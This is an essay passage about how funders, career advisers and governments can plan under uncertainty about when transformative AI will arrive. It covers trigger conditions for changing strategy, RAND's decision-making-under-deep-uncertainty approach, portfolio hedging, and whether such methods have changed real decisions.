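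A good condition for switching projects is much more likely to be met if AI will arrive late than if it won't. Suppose a funder gives late arrival an 8% chance and prefers Project A, but would prefer Project B if that chance were above 10%. The funder thinks models have an 80% chance of missing a benchmark if AI will arrive late and a 20% chance if it will arrive sooner. If models miss the benchmark, the chance of late arrival rises to about 26%, so the funder should switch to B.

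By that standard, a fall in investment is a doubtful condition, because it could result from high interest rates or a financial crisis rather than stalled progress. A benchmark has the opposite problem, because models may pass it without gaining the abilities that matter. Waiting until 2030 to check would also lose four years in which a slow project could have grown.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped saying "by 2030" and wrote that transformative AI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. If it had published the conditions under which it would change its strategy, readers could have checked whether a change of that size met them.

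Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that government planners reconsider their assumptions about long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second may be close, since Anthropic reported that Claude led more than a quarter of its research and development by August 2026, though that is a different measure. Both examples would lead planners to take late arrival less seriously. A balanced list would also include evidence for taking it more seriously, such as a year in which much more computing power brought little improvement.

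The RAND researchers also warn against treating such signs as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but none of these achievements alone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what each achievement means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer regular reviews based on a fixed list of indicators. A career adviser could probably follow a written rule more easily than a government could, because far fewer people would have to agree that its condition had been met.

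### Planning without a single date

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a group of methods for planning when experts can't agree on the probabilities. Planners test several plans against many possible futures to find when each would fail. They then favour plans that work acceptably in most of those futures and that they can change as they learn more, rather than choosing the best plan for one forecast.

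Sarma and colleagues at RAND apply this kind of thinking to AGI. They compare it to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend some investments regardless of whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a completely different kind of system. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, and the researchers want officials to state openly which timelines they are assuming.

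They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, and their planners should assume that dangerous abilities will come at the early end of the plausible range. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to pass the laws and set up the programmes, so they have to begin before the losses appear.

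Other researchers have made similar proposals. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that officials should be ready to adapt their plans whether or not they expect much from AI. They point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and on keeping its long-term options open. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security and industry experts to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking in any case.

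These methods prevent a planner from relying on one arrival year, but they don't guarantee that late arrival gets enough attention. A planner who wants every project to do reasonably well in most futures would choose Project A and reject Project B, despite B's higher expected value. Applying the test to a whole portfolio works better, because an even split between A and B achieves something no matter when AI arrives and yields 55 units if it arrives late.

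Planners are also limited to testing futures that somebody has described. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, though perhaps at different rates. They say that a long stagnation is plausible and would greatly change the strategic situation, but don't develop that scenario in detail. They also warn planners against relying on comfortable futures, and expect plans for hard cases to also work in easier ones. This expectation is close to Greenblatt's claim about carry-over and has the same limits. For example, a government ready for a sudden leap in 2028 might still be unprepared for 20 years of gradual job losses.

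### Has any of this changed a decision?

Nobody has shown that a portfolio, a set of written conditions or a method for deep uncertainty has led an AI funder or government to choose differently. Sarma and colleagues report that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts in general. One reason is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. They recommend forecasting what would happen under each policy, and think senior officials will have to insist on it, because planners rarely start using forecasts on their own.

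A few people have reported effects on their own thinking. Ord changed his mind about writing another book after considering his whole distribution. Someone who heard him give a talk on broad timelines said it may have greatly sped up their thinking about an important life decision, though it didn't change what they decided. Forethought's two researchers had expected the future to be more valuable the later AI arrived, but reported that after their own exercise they thought this was far from obvious.

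Coefficient Giving's policy of hedging across timelines is the nearest example from a large organisation. It shows that a funder can adopt a portfolio, but not which grants would have been different without one. A funder could test this by having its staff rank the same proposals twice, first using their usual method and then after estimating each project's value for early, middle and late arrival. If the rankings matched, the extra work would have made no difference. If slow projects moved up and the funder then paid for them, that would be the first good evidence that using the whole forecast changes what people do.
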